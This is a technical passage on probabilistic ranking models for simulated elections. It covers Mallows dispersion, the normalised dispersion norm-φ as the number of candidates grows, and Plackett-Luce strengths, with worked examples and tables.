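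The estimate is therefore as hard to compute as any Kemeny ranking. *Consensus ranking under the exponential model* (Meilă, Phadnis and colleagues, 2012) gives an exact search that uses only the pair shares. It builds the central ranking from the top and drops partial rankings that cannot lead to the best total. The search is fast when the votes cluster tightly, but in the worst case it still has to examine m! possibilities.

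Two profiles therefore get the same fit if, for every pair of candidates, the same share of voters prefers one to the other, even if their voters' rankings differ. If half the voters rank abc and half cba, every possible centre is on average 1.5 swaps from the votes, and the best φ is 1. A uniform profile also gives φ = 1, so the fitted φ cannot be used to distinguish two opposed camps from no pattern at all.

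Once the centre is known, the estimate of φ is the value at which the expected distance equals the observed average distance. For the six voters used earlier (three abc, one bac, two cab), the Kemeny ranking abc is 5 swaps away in total, or 0.833 per voter. The expected distance reaches 0.833 at φ = 0.454. This estimate is imprecise because there are only six voters, and its standard error is about 0.22. Matching the average distance also doesn't guarantee that the model matches the share of voters holding each ranking. The fitted model puts 9% of voters on cab and 19% on acb, whereas two of the six voters hold cab and none holds acb.

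As with the agreement index, small samples make voters look more united than they are. Tang proves that the estimate of θ is too high on average for every sample size, even if the central ranking is known. An unknown centre makes this worse, because the Kemeny ranking is at least as close to the sampled votes as the true centre is. With a single voter, the Kemeny ranking is that voter's own vote, so the distance is 0 and the fitted φ is 0. Six voters who rank three candidates by impartial culture are on average 1.03 swaps from their Kemeny ranking, which corresponds to φ = 0.59, although the true value is 1.

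The central ranking is easier to find. Tang's bound on the probability of picking the wrong one shrinks exponentially as voters are added. With three candidates, φ = 0.5 and 100 voters, the bound is just under 2%. With ten candidates and the same φ, reaching that bound takes about 360 voters.

### A separate dispersion for each position

We can also describe a voter in the Mallows model as filling in the ballot from the top. For first place, the voter chooses among all candidates with probabilities proportional to 1, φ, φ² and so on down the central ranking. For second place, the voter does the same with the candidates that remain, and so on down the ballot. In Marden's example, the central ranking is abcde and the vote is bdeca. The voter skips one candidate (a) to choose b, two (a and c) to choose d, the same two to choose e, and one (a) to choose c. The skips add up to 6, which is the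 swap distance between the vote and the central ranking.

In the ordinary Mallows model, each skipped candidate multiplies the probability of a ranking by the same φ at every position. In 1986, Fligner and Verducci gave each position its own dispersion, which produces the generalised Mallows model. With three candidates there are two values, since the last position leaves no choice. If φ is 0.2 for first place and 1 for second, 81% of voters put a first, and they are equally likely to order b and c either way. Among all voters, 82% rank a above b, but only 56% rank b above c. An ordinary Mallows model with the same expected distance has φ = 0.387, and 72% of its voters rank a above b and 72% rank b above c. The generalised model can represent an electorate that agrees on its favourite and is indifferent to the rest, which the ordinary model cannot.

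The dispersion parameters can also be assigned to candidates instead of positions. Meilă and colleagues use this version, which counts, for each candidate, how many candidates below it in the central ranking a voter places above it. Each φ is estimated from the average of its candidate's count. The best-fitting central ranking is no longer necessarily the Kemeny ranking, because disagreements now have different weights.

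Estimates from real ballots need care even in this simple extension. Tang fitted a generalised model that assumes an endless list of candidates to 15,449 ballots, many of them incomplete, from the American Psychological Association's 1980 presidential election, which had five candidates. The estimates of θ were 0.46 for first place and 0.54 for second, or φ = 0.63 and 0.58. These imply that voters skipped 1.7 and 1.4 candidates on average. But with five candidates, a voter can skip at most four for first place and three for second, and in a five-candidate model the same averages correspond to φ of about 0.87 and 0.92. These values are much closer to impartial culture, and they suggest slightly more disagreement about second place than first, rather than less.

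Opinions differ on whether the generalised Mallows model's extra parameters are worth having. With ten candidates, the model has nine dispersion parameters, and *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation* (2021) calls it too flexible in many cases. *Optimal Learning of Mallows Block Model* (2019) offers a compromise in which groups of positions share a dispersion parameter.

### Other distances

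Replacing the swap distance while keeping a single φ also changes the kind of disagreement. Marden lists several alternatives, including the footrule, which adds up how many places each candidate has moved, and Spearman's distance, which adds up the squares of those numbers. The swap distance remains the usual choice partly because its Z is simple. Vitelli and colleagues note that computing Z is NP-hard for the footrule and Spearman's distance, and they approximate it for long rankings.

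*On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (Feng and Tang, 2022) proposes a distance that gives more weight to the top of the ballot. The distance is a sum over the pairs of adjacent candidates in the vote that are in the opposite order to the central ranking. Each such pair adds the number of positions below its upper candidate. With four candidates and central ranking abcd, the vote dbac has reversed pairs starting at the first and second positions, so its distance is 3 + 2 = 5, whereas its swap distance is 4.

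For three candidates, the new distances from abc are 1 for acb and bca, 2 for bac and cab, and 3 for cba. With φ = 0.5, Z is still 2.625, but bac and bca have swapped probabilities. Although the distance is meant to protect the top of the ranking, bac, which only exchanges the top two candidates, now has probability 0.095, while bca, which drops the favourite to last place, has 0.190.

Feng and Tang chose it because it makes first choices easy to calculate. When voters choose from any set of candidates, their probabilities of picking each one, taken in the order of the central ranking, are proportional to 1, φ, φ² and so on. They therefore put any two candidates in the central order with probability 1/(1 + φ), however far apart the two are in that ranking. With ten candidates and φ = 0.5, a vote disagrees with the central ranking on an average of 15 of the 45 pairs, about twice as many as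 under the ordinary Mallows model. So the same φ represents a different amount of disagreement in the two models, and here the disagreement is spread evenly over near and distant pairs.

In *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025) estimate the distance from the data. They raise the number of places each candidate has moved to a power α, add up the results, and fit α together with the centre and the dispersion. The distance is the footrule when α is 1 and Spearman's when α is 2. When α is small, one long move adds little to the distance compared with many short ones.

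Alimohammadi and Asgari fitted the model to rankings of ten American college teams by media outlets and analysts, and found α = 0.44 for football and 1.10 for basketball. Moving a team nine places adds 2.6 times as much distance as moving it one place in the football model, and 11 times as much in the basketball model. They conclude that large upsets in the order are more common in football. On held-out rankings, the model with the learned distance ordered 59.9% of basketball pairs correctly, against 56.4% with the swap distance. For football the figures were 53.5% and 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

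The difference between the sports almost disappeared with 100 teams, where α was 0.003 for football and 0.002 for basketball. At such values the distance does little more than count the teams that are out of place. Part of the change may come from a shortcut in the calculation, which excluded moves of more than seven places. Either way, the same sport gave α = 1.10 with ten teams and almost 0 with a hundred, so the exponent describes the particular fit more than the sport.

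## The same dispersion value with more candidates

Raising the number of candidates m while keeping the Mallows dispersion φ fixed changes more than the size of the profiles. Researchers testing how a voting rule or an algorithm copes with more candidates usually do this and expect the profiles to be otherwise alike. Drawing φ at random between 0 and 1, or stepping through evenly spaced values, does not spread profiles evenly from unanimity to impartial culture either, though researchers with no particular electorate in mind often do so expecting that it will. Boehmer and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on the Mallows model, list eleven papers that followed one practice or the other, including Lu and Boutilier's, and remark that hardly anyone justifies either.

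### Why a fixed φ means less and less disagreement

In repeated insertion, each new candidate is placed above at most φ/(1 − φ) of those already on the list, on average, however long the list is. This limit is one candidate at φ = 0.5 and four at φ = 0.8. Each added candidate therefore increases the expected swap distance by no more than this limit. The number of pairs grows much faster, since the hundredth candidate adds 99.

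In the table, the last two columns divide the expected distance by its value under impartial culture, which is half the number of pairs.

| Candidates | Pairs | Expected distance, φ = 0.5 | Relative to impartial culture, φ = 0.5 | Relative to impartial culture, φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.48 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 45 | 7.27 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 190 | 17.26 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 47.26 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
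| 100 | 4,950 | 97.26 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

At φ = 0.5, a voter disagrees with the central ranking on average on about one in six pairs of candidates when there are ten candidates, and on about one in fifty when there are a hundred. For every φ below 1, this share falls towards 0 as candidates are added.

Evenly spaced dispersion values fail for the same reason. Some papers use 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, which with ten candidates give relative distances of 0.56, 0.71, 0.86 and 1, about evenly spaced. With a hundred candidates they give 0.09, 0.15, 0.31 and 1, so the experiment has three electorates whose voters agree fairly strongly, one whose rankings are completely random, and nothing in between.

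### The normalised dispersion

In 2021 Boehmer and colleagues proposed choosing the relative distance first and working out φ from it. The resulting parameter is the normalised dispersion:

norm-φ = (expected swap distance from the central ranking) / (m(m − 1)/4)

Norm-φ is 0 when all votes are identical and 1 under impartial culture, for any number of candidates. It can be computed from φ with the expected-distance formula given earlier. No closed formula is known for computing φ from norm-φ, but the expected distance always rises with φ, so binary search can find the right value. Suppose we want norm-φ = 0.5 with ten candidates, which means an expected distance of 11.25. At φ = 0.5 the distance is 7.27, which is too small. At 0.75 it is 14.24, which is too large, and at 0.625 it is 10.44, which is too small. Continuing to halve the interval leads to φ = 0.653. The sampler then uses that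 φ in the ordinary Mallows model, so norm-φ changes how a researcher chooses the parameter but not the form of the distribution.

The 2021 paper gives φ for several sizes:

| norm-φ | 5 candidates | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.209 | 0.345 | 0.567 | 0.724 |
| 0.3 | 0.321 | 0.477 | 0.641 | 0.815 | 0.898 |
| 0.5 | 0.504 | 0.653 | 0.784 | 0.899 | 0.946 |
| 0.7 | 0.687 | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
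| 0.9 | 0.886 | 0.930 | 0.961 | 0.983 | 0.991 |

With five candidates, φ and norm-φ nearly coincide, so the problem is easy to miss in small elections. With eight, φ = 0.5 already corresponds to norm-φ = 0.38. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* calls the conversion nearly linear at that size, which is generous. For a fixed norm-φ, (1 − φ) × m approaches a constant as the number of candidates m grows. At norm-φ = 0.5 the constant is about 5.7, so φ must be about 0.994 with a thousand candidates.

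The table also shows that drawing φ uniformly between 0 and 1 mostly gives low values of norm-φ when there are many candidates. The chance that norm-φ falls below 0.5 equals the entry in the 0.5 row, which is 50% with five candidates and 95% with a hundred. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026), in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, suggest norm-φ between 0.2 and 0.7 for simulating realistic elections with the Mallows model. With a hundred candidates, a uniform draw of φ lands in that range about one time in eight. Boehmer and colleagues found a trend towards larger values of φ in their survey of election experiments, and they think these results justify it.

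Two differences in notation can trip up a reader. The 2021 paper divides the expected distance by the number of pairs, not by half of it, and calls the result rel-φ. Since impartial culture reverses half the pairs, rel-φ reaches 0.5 there, and **rel-φ is half of norm-φ**. The original table therefore lists φ = 0.653 for ten candidates under rel-φ = 0.25. The paper's best value for political elections, rel-φ = 0.375, means norm-φ = 0.75 and φ of about 0.83 with ten candidates. Anyone who enters 0.375 as norm-φ gets φ of about 0.55 and far too orderly an electorate. (Values of rel-φ above 0.5 only produce votes that cluster around the reverse of the central ranking.)

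*Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (2026) uses the normalised model but writes its parameter as plain φ, which readers could mistake for the classic parameter. With the paper's 8 candidates, a value of 0.5 corresponds to 0.61 in the classic formula. The formula for expected swaps in the 2021 paper's appendix is wrong. It adds up the probabilities of all distances without multiplying each by its distance, so it gives 1 for every φ.

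### What norm-φ means as agreement

Norm-φ translates directly into the agreement index. Take two candidates, and let p be the share of voters who keep them in central order. In a very large Mallows electorate p exceeds 1/2 for every pair, so the gap between the two sides is 2p − 1, or 1 − 2(1 − p). The quantity 1 − p is the chance that a vote reverses the pair. Averaged over all pairs, it equals the expected swap distance divided by the number of pairs, which is norm-φ/2. Hence

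agreement index = 1 − 2 × norm-φ/2 = 1 − norm-φ.

An electorate with norm-φ = 0.3 has an agreement index of 0.7 whether it ranks five candidates or five hundred. With the classic parameter φ, the index depends on the number of candidates. At φ = 0.8, it is 0.18 with 5 candidates, 0.29 with 10, 0.47 with 20, 0.72 with 50 and 0.85 with 100. As before, the index is somewhat higher in small samples of voters.

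The equation covers only agreement. In their paper on elections of different sizes, Faliszewski and colleagues measured the distance between profiles in agreement, diversity and polarization together. They compared 16-candidate profiles with profiles of 8 to 24 candidates from the same culture, with 192 voters in each. For Mallows profiles, they used norm-φ of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The distances stayed small but grew slowly with more candidates. Since norm-φ fixes the agreement index, most of this drift probably comes from the diversity and polarization indices, which depend on the number of candidates even for uniformity.

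### What each parameter holds constant

Repeated insertion adds candidates in the order of the central ranking, and later insertions don't change the relative order of earlier candidates. Adding candidates at a fixed φ is therefore equivalent to adding them at the bottom of the central ranking. For example, drawing rankings of a hundred candidates at φ = 0.5 and keeping only the ten that the central ranking places highest gives the same distribution as drawing rankings of those ten alone at φ = 0.5.

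Adding candidates at a fixed norm-φ is more like drawing them at random from the whole range of quality. Boehmer and colleagues tested this by simulation. They drew profiles of 100 rankings over 200 candidates, deleted random candidates until m remained, and compared the result with profiles drawn directly for m candidates. The two methods gave the most popular candidate nearly the same share of first places when they used the same norm-φ, but very different shares when they used the same φ.

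They offer no theory for this, but one part of it has a short proof. When candidates are deleted at random, every pair is equally likely to remain, so the expected share of reversed pairs is the same in the shortened rankings as in the full ones, and norm-φ does not change. The shortened rankings no longer follow a Mallows model exactly, so the match in other respects has to be checked by simulation.

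The contrast is clearest for the candidate at the top of the central ranking. This candidate comes first in a vote with probability (1 − φ)/(1 − φᵐ), and its expected position is 1/(1 − φ) − mφᵐ/(1 − φᵐ). The table shows its first-place share and its relative average position. A relative position of 0% means always first and 100% means always last, and impartial culture gives 50%.

| Candidates | First place, φ = 0.5 | Relative position, φ = 0.5 | First place, norm-φ = 0.5 | Relative position, norm-φ = 0.5 |
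|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 21% | 51% | 21% |
| 10 | 50% | 11% | 35% | 19% |
| 20 | 50% | 5% | 22% | 18% |
| 50 | 50% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 50% | 1% | 5% | 17% |

As the number of candidates grows, a fixed φ keeps the favourite's chance of ranking first close to 1 − φ. If norm-φ is fixed instead, the favourite's relative average position stays nearly constant, but its chance of ranking first falls because there are more rivals of similar quality.

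At a fixed φ, the share of voters who reverse the best two candidates doesn't depend on how many others there are, and with a hundred candidates almost no voters rank the worst above the best. At norm-φ = 0.5, the share who reverse the best two rises from 34% with five candidates to 49% with a hundred, and the share who rank the worst above the best levels off at about 1.5%.

In simulations with a fixed number of voters, the candidate ranked first in the central ranking had a roughly constant chance of winning as candidates were added at a fixed φ. This held under plurality, under Borda, and when winning meant beating every rival in pairwise majorities. At a fixed norm-φ, the chance fell. So norm-φ, like φ, is not a neutral way to compare elections with different numbers of candidates, because it keeps only the average agreement constant.

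Boehmer and colleagues show that this conflict arises for any property whose expected value moves steadily in one direction as φ rises. They rescale each property so that unanimity and impartial culture mark the ends of its range. A parameter covers a property if, as candidates are added, the property's expected value approaches a different limit for each parameter value and these limits fill the whole range. A parameter cannot distinguish a property if all parameter values strictly between 0 and 1 lead to the same limit. They prove that **whenever norm-φ covers a property, φ cannot distinguish it, and whenever φ covers a property, norm-φ cannot distinguish it**.

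The proof uses the fact that, for any fixed positive norm-φ, however small, the matching φ rises towards 1 as candidates are added and eventually exceeds any fixed φ below 1. After that, if norm-φ covers a property, the property's value at the fixed φ must lie between its value under unanimity and its value at the small norm-φ. This holds for arbitrarily small norm-φ, so at any fixed φ below 1 the property tends to its value under unanimity. The same reasoning in reverse shows that a property covered by φ tends to its impartial-culture value at any fixed positive norm-φ.

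The share of votes that equal the central ranking falls as candidates are added, even if φ or norm-φ stays fixed. At φ = 0.5, the share is one vote in 296 with ten candidates and one in about 303,000 with twenty. It approaches zero at every fixed φ above 0, and it shrinks even faster at a fixed norm-φ.

A researcher therefore has to ask which feature of the votes affects the result. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) simulates users in several groups, each with its own Mallows model over 20 candidates, and sets φ to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. These values correspond to norm-φ of 0.02, 0.18 and 0.75, so by average agreement, users within each group are close to unanimous at the first two settings. But one of the tested committees consists of the top candidate from each group's central ranking, and it represents users well only if enough of them share their group's first choice. The chance that a user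 does so is 90%, 50% and 11% at the three settings. The committee did well at small φ and failed at 0.9. Plain φ suits this test because it controls how likely users are to share their group's first choice.

### Football teams, songs and cyclists

To see which parameter stays constant in real rankings, Boehmer and colleagues chose the three data sets with the widest spread of candidate numbers in a collection by Boehmer and Schaar. In the American college football data, each profile contains media outlets' team rankings from one week. Some outlets rank only the upper division's teams, about 125, and others rank about 245 teams across two divisions. In the Spotify data, each profile contains a country's daily song charts for one month, limited to songs that appear every day. In the Tour de France data, each profile is one edition of the race and contains one ranking per stage, limited to riders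 who finished every stage.

Real profiles have no known central ranking, and finding the Kemeny ranking is too hard for lists this long, so the researchers measured each profile's positionwise distance from identity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In all three data sets, this distance stayed about level as the number of candidates changed. In Mallows profiles, it stays level at a fixed norm-φ but falls at a fixed φ as the number of candidates grows.

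In the Spotify charts, the fitted φ is about 0.6 for profiles with 50 to 60 songs and about 0.8 for profiles with 160 songs. Both values correspond to a norm-φ of about 0.10 (taking 55 songs for the shorter charts), so the higher φ does not mean that the longer charts are more chaotic. Simulating 160 songs with the φ of 0.6 fitted to the shorter charts would give a norm-φ of 0.04, less than half the disagreement in the real charts.

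In the football data, an average of 49% of votes from outlets that rank both divisions put the most popular team first. If we delete the lower-division teams from the same rankings, the share rises to 63%, which is possible only if some outlets put a lower-division team first. A Mallows model with 125 teams gives 63% when φ = 0.37. With 245 teams, the same φ again predicts 63%, while the same norm-φ predicts about 46%, much closer to the observed 49%. The top team's relative average position was also nearly the same in the shortened rankings (0.010) and the full ones (0.011), as norm-φ predicts.

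This is fair evidence against a constant φ in these three settings, though none of them varies only the number of candidates. The Spotify profiles exclude any song that drops off the chart for even one day, so a profile with few songs may come from a volatile month, and Tour de France profiles of different sizes come from different years. The positionwise distance is also a rough substitute for swap distance. Boehmer and colleagues recommend norm-φ as a general default, but advise researchers with a particular application to check how their own data change with the number of candidates.

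### When the classic parameter fits better

They also describe a situation that favors the classic parameter. Websites publish lists of the best smartphones, and a longer list adds phones that are worse than those already on it. Growing a list from ten phones to twenty in this way gives reviewers no reason to be less sure about the best two. The share of reviewers who put the best two in the right order stays the same at a fixed φ, but would fall from 60% to 56% at norm-φ = 0.5.

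How new candidates enter the list is therefore a practical guide to which parameter to hold constant. The natural choice is φ if they join at the bottom, as when a cut-off moves from the top ten to the top twenty, and norm-φ if they could appear anywhere in the order, as when more films are drawn from a catalogue or more people apply for a post. The choice takes some care because, in the football rankings, adding a lower division looks like a clear case of adding weaker candidates, yet the share of first places behaved more as norm-φ predicts.

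### Two conclusions that φ does not support

The first example is *Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi, 2014), which develops methods for finding the favourite candidate, or the whole central ranking, by asking randomly chosen voters to compare two candidates at a time. As Boehmer and colleagues recount, the paper tested one method against a baseline at φ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With 10 candidates, the method outperformed the baseline at the small values of φ. With 20, it also did so at larger values, and the paper concluded that the method's advantage had become more pronounced.

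With 10 candidates the four settings mean norm-φ of 0.04, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.56, but with 20 they mean 0.02, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.37. Every setting became more orderly. In terms of average agreement, φ = 0.7 with 20 candidates matches φ of about 0.54 with 10. A method that does well on orderly profiles would therefore win at higher values of φ even if extra candidates gave it no advantage whatever. Boehmer and colleagues illustrate this with an invented algorithm that beats its rival whenever disagreement is below a third of the maximum. By the conversion above, it would win up to φ = 0.51 with 10 candidates and up to φ = 0.67 with 20. (They use 0.4 and 0.6 as rough limits.)

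The original design does have an advantage, because a fixed φ keeps the closest comparisons equally hard as candidates are added. The bounds that Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove on the number of comparisons depend on (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), the gap between the shares of voters who prefer each of two neighbouring candidates. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound for each pair grows with the inverse square of this gap. At norm-φ = 0.5 the gap shrinks from 0.21 with 10 candidates to 0.12 with 20, so each close comparison takes about three times as many questions. The finding therefore holds for electorates with the same φ, but it does not show that the method copes better with more candidates when overall agreement stays the same.

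In the second example, an invented survey, a company asks people to rank 5 drafts of a conventional television advertisement and then 25 drafts of a provocative one. The fitted dispersion is 0.5 for the conventional drafts and 0.9 for the provocative ones. Managers conclude that opinions vary far more on the provocative drafts, fear a public relations problem, and choose the most popular conventional draft.

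Boehmer and colleagues call this reading questionable because the two values of φ come from lists of different lengths. Converting them gives a norm-φ of 0.50 for the conventional drafts and 0.70 for the provocative ones, or agreement indices of 0.50 and 0.30. People do disagree more about the provocative drafts, but the difference is about half the difference between the raw values, and a slightly different survey result would have reversed it. The two surveys would show equal disagreement if the fitted φ for the 25 provocative drafts were about 0.82. If it were 0.7, still well above the conventional drafts' 0.5, their norm-φ would be only 0.31, and the managers would have rejected the drafts on which people agreed more.

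## Plackett-Luce strengths

A Mallows model has one parameter for the amount of disagreement, and the central ranking determines which candidates it affects. The Plackett-Luce model gives every candidate a strength, so a researcher can make simulated voters agree about one candidate and disagree about another.

In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce presented a theory of how people pick one option from a set. Plackett's *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975) defined distributions over whole rankings and applied them to election votes, among other data. For m candidates, Plackett's distributions can have up to m! − 1 parameters, enough to reproduce any pattern of rankings. The Plackett-Luce model has only m − 1, because multiplying all m strengths by the same factor leaves the ranking probabilities unchanged. With ten candidates, that is 9 parameters instead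 of 3,628,799.

### Filling the ballot from the top

A Plackett-Luce voter picks a favourite from all the candidates, each with probability proportional to its strength. The voter then picks the next-best from those that remain, again in proportion to strength, and goes on until the ballot is full. If the candidates on a vote have strengths v₁, v₂, …, vₘ from top to bottom, the vote has probability

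v₁/(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) × v₂/(v₂ + … + vₘ) × … × vₘ₋₁/(vₘ₋₁ + vₘ).

Let a, b and c have strengths 4, 2 and 1. To cast the vote bac, a voter must first pick b from all three candidates, with probability 2/7, and then pick a over c, with probability 4/5. The vote therefore has probability 8/35, or about 0.229. The last column gives the Mallows probabilities for central ranking abc and φ = 0.5.

| Ranking | Choices | Plackett-Luce, strengths 4, 2, 1 | Mallows, φ = 0.5 |
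|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 4/7 × 2/3 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| acb | 4/7 × 1/3 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| bac | 2/7 × 4/5 | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| bca | 2/7 × 1/5 | 0.057 | 0.095 |
| cab | 1/7 × 2/3 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| cba | 1/7 × 1/3 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The most likely vote always lists the candidates from strongest to weakest, and the least likely is its reverse. Equal strengths give impartial culture. No finite strengths give unanimity, but the model approaches it as the ratios between strengths grow. Software packages treat strengths of zero differently. The sampler documented in PrefSampling's *Plackett-Luce Models* rejects them, while *General Vocabulary*, the glossary of the election-simulation package VoteKit, explains that a candidate with strength 0 lands at the bottom of every ballot.

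### Why bac and bca differ

The two models give the same shares of first places, with any number of candidates, if each strength is φ times the one above it. With candidates a, b and c, they differ only in the odds for second place when b comes first. In the Mallows model, removing b makes a and c neighbours in the central ranking, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of a, as for any neighbours. In the Plackett-Luce model, a keeps strength 4 and c keeps strength 1, so the odds are 4 to 1. If a or c comes first, the remaining two candidates are already neighbours, and the odds are 2 to 1 in both models.

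The difference grows with more candidates. Suppose there are ten candidates, each half as strong as the one before, and a voter has put the second, third and fourth strongest at the top of the ballot. The odds that the voter ranks the strongest next, rather than the fifth strongest, are 16 to 1. In the Mallows model with φ = 0.5, the odds are 2 to 1 once all the candidates between those two have been ranked, no matter how many there were.

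The Plackett-Luce voters therefore reverse candidates who are far apart less often. They put candidates three places apart in the right order 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the Mallows voters. Over all 45 pairs, a Plackett-Luce vote differs from the strongest-first ranking on 5.98 pairs on average, and a Mallows vote differs from its centre on 7.27. So the two models produce different amounts of disagreement even though they give each candidate the same chance of coming first and each pair of neighbours the same chance of being in the right order.

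### Strengths as noisy scores

A second way to draw the same votes uses scores instead of choices. Each voter gives every candidate a score equal to the logarithm of its strength plus random noise, then ranks the candidates by score. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce formula exactly. Models that rank by noisy scores are called random utility models. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) recommends them over Condorcet's model, in which a voter errs with the same probability on every pair. In random utility models, the chance of error shrinks as the gap in strength grows. Ranking by numerical scores also never produces a cycle, so no voter has to start again.

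To draw a score, a computer takes a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates ln v − ln(−ln U), where v is the strength. If a, b and c have strengths 4, 2 and 1 and their random numbers are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, their scores are 0.55, 1.06 and 0.67, so the vote is bca.

If each candidate has an alarm that rings after a random waiting time of (−ln U)/v, the average wait is 1/v. Reversing the order of the scores gives the order of these waiting times, so the ranking is the order in which the alarms ring. Each alarm's chance of ringing first is proportional to its v. The waiting times also have no memory, so after one alarm rings, the others behave as if they had just started. The next ring is therefore a fresh choice among the remaining candidates, in proportion to their strengths, which is the procedure for filling the ballot.

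The noise added to each candidate's score has a standard deviation of about 1.28. Doubling a candidate's strength raises its score by 0.69, about half a standard deviation, so one voter in three still ranks a candidate above a rival twice as strong.

Gumbel noise is used mainly because it gives a simple formula for the probability of a ranking. Normally distributed noise, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, seems at least as natural but gives no such formula. When Azari Soufiani and his co-authors fitted models with each kind of noise to votes from a public election and to a survey about sushi, normal noise fitted better unless the sample was small.

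### Independence from other candidates

For two candidates with strengths v and w, the probability that a voter ranks the first above the second is

v/(v + w).

This holds because, when the voter first picks one of the two, the odds between them are v to w, whatever other candidates remain. With strengths 4, 2 and 1, a beats b with probability 4/6, which matches the total of 0.667 for the three rankings that put a above b. By the same reasoning, the order of any subset of candidates follows a Plackett-Luce model with the same strengths. *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (El Mesaoudi-Paul, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2020) uses this property in a method that learns which few options to shortlist.

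The Mallows model lacks this property. At φ = 0.5, voters who rank only a and c put a above c with probability 0.667, but adding b between them in the central ranking raises that probability to 0.762. In the Plackett-Luce example, the probability is 0.8 with or without b.

Luce based the theory on an independence assumption, the choice axiom, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. Goodman and Nguyen note that the axiom, together with Luce's postulate about how choices make up a ranking, leads to the Plackett-Luce family. They derive the axiom from a condition they call Independence from the Past. In the Plackett-Luce model, the order in which a voter fills the top places gives no information about the order of the rest. Among voters who rank b first, a beats c with probability 4/5, the same as among all voters. In the Mallows model, the probability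 that a beats c is 0.762 among all voters but 0.667 among those who rank b first.

The standard objection dates from 1960, when the economist Gérard Debreu reviewed Luce's book. Blavatskyy (2023) retells it as a choice between a car and a blue bus. Suppose travellers split evenly between the two, so their strengths are equal. If a red bus is added that differs from the blue one only in colour, half the travellers should still take the car, and the rest should divide between the two buses. But the red bus must have the same strength as the blue one, so all three strengths are equal and the car's share in the model falls to a third.

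The problem is clearer in full rankings. If a car and two buses have equal strengths, a third of simulated voters rank the car between the buses. A voter who cares only about the difference between a car and a bus would rank the car first or last.

Two similar candidates from one party pose the same problem in an election. A voter who dislikes one probably dislikes the other, but the model draws each candidate's noise independently, so a low draw for one does not make a low draw for the other more likely. Changing the noise distribution does not help, because three equally strong candidates with independent, identically distributed noise still get a third of the first places each. The problem matters most when candidates come in natural groups, such as parties or film genres, and much less for a list of unrelated applicants.

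If every voter in a large electorate has the same strengths, independence also means that extra candidates don't change which of the original candidates gets the most first places. The newcomers take first places from each of them in proportion to what they had. Vote-splitting can make a popular candidate lose a plurality election only if voters' strengths differ. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, a study of how well voting rules serve voters who can report only rankings, Alipour and Goyal (2026) allow each voter different strengths and prove that plurality then suffers from the spoiler effect, even though every ballot follows the Plackett-Luce formula.

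### Where the disagreement falls

If one candidate is r times as strong as another, two random voters disagree about the pair with probability 2r/(1 + r)². This follows from the earlier formula 2p(1 − p), with p = r/(1 + r). The probability is 0.5 at r = 1, 0.44 at r = 2, 0.32 at r = 4, 0.17 at r = 10 and 0.02 at r = 100.

Each pair of candidates has its own ratio of strengths, so a researcher can place the disagreement almost anywhere along the ranking. With four candidates of strengths 20, 1, 1 and 1, voters agree on the favourite and order the others at random. With strengths 20, 20, 1 and 1, voters put each of the two front-runners above each of the others 95% of the time, but split evenly over which front-runner is better. The agreement index in a large electorate is 0.45 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. An ordinary Mallows model can match either index, but it would spread the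 disagreement evenly over neighbouring pairs.

### Noise scales and fixed ratios

Most experiments generate all the strengths from a rule with a single parameter instead of choosing each one separately. The rule determines how the model behaves as the number of candidates changes.

Alipour and Goyal give each voter a utility u between 0 and 1 for every candidate and set the candidate's strength for that voter to e^(βu). This is the same as ranking candidates by utility plus Gumbel noise of scale 1/β, so a larger β means less noise. Doubling β squares every ratio between strengths, so strengths of 4, 2 and 1 become 16, 4 and 1. Because utilities differ by at most 1, no candidate can be more than e^β times as strong as another for the same voter. At β = 1, a voter ranks a candidate with utility 0 above one with utility 1 with probability 27%.

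β alone is a poor guide to how much voters disagree, because disagreement also depends on how widely the utilities are spread. Suppose all voters share the same utilities, which the simulator draws uniformly between 0 and 1. Then the average probability that two voters disagree about a pair is 0.48 at β = 1, 0.29 at β = 5 and 0.17 at β = 10. If the utilities were all between 0.4 and 0.6, the same values of β would give more disagreement, especially at β = 5 and β = 10.

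Another method draws the logarithm of each strength from a normal distribution, which makes the strengths log-normal. The standard deviation of that normal distribution plays the same role as β. When it is 0, the strengths are equal and the average chance of disagreement is 0.5. The average falls to 0.36 at a standard deviation of 1 and 0.24 at 2.

The average does not depend on the number of candidates under either recipe. Each candidate's strength is a separate draw from the same distribution, so all pairs are alike, and by independence the other candidates do not affect a pair.

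Strengths can instead fall by a fixed ratio from each place to the next. Kruger and Schneckenburger used a ratio of two, which gives three candidates the strengths 4, 2 and 1. Lengthening the list then adds weaker and weaker candidates at the bottom, and most of the new pairs are so unequal that few voters disagree about their order. With a ratio of two and a hundred candidates, the strongest is about 6 × 10²⁹ times as strong as the weakest.

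### Drawing strengths from a Dirichlet distribution

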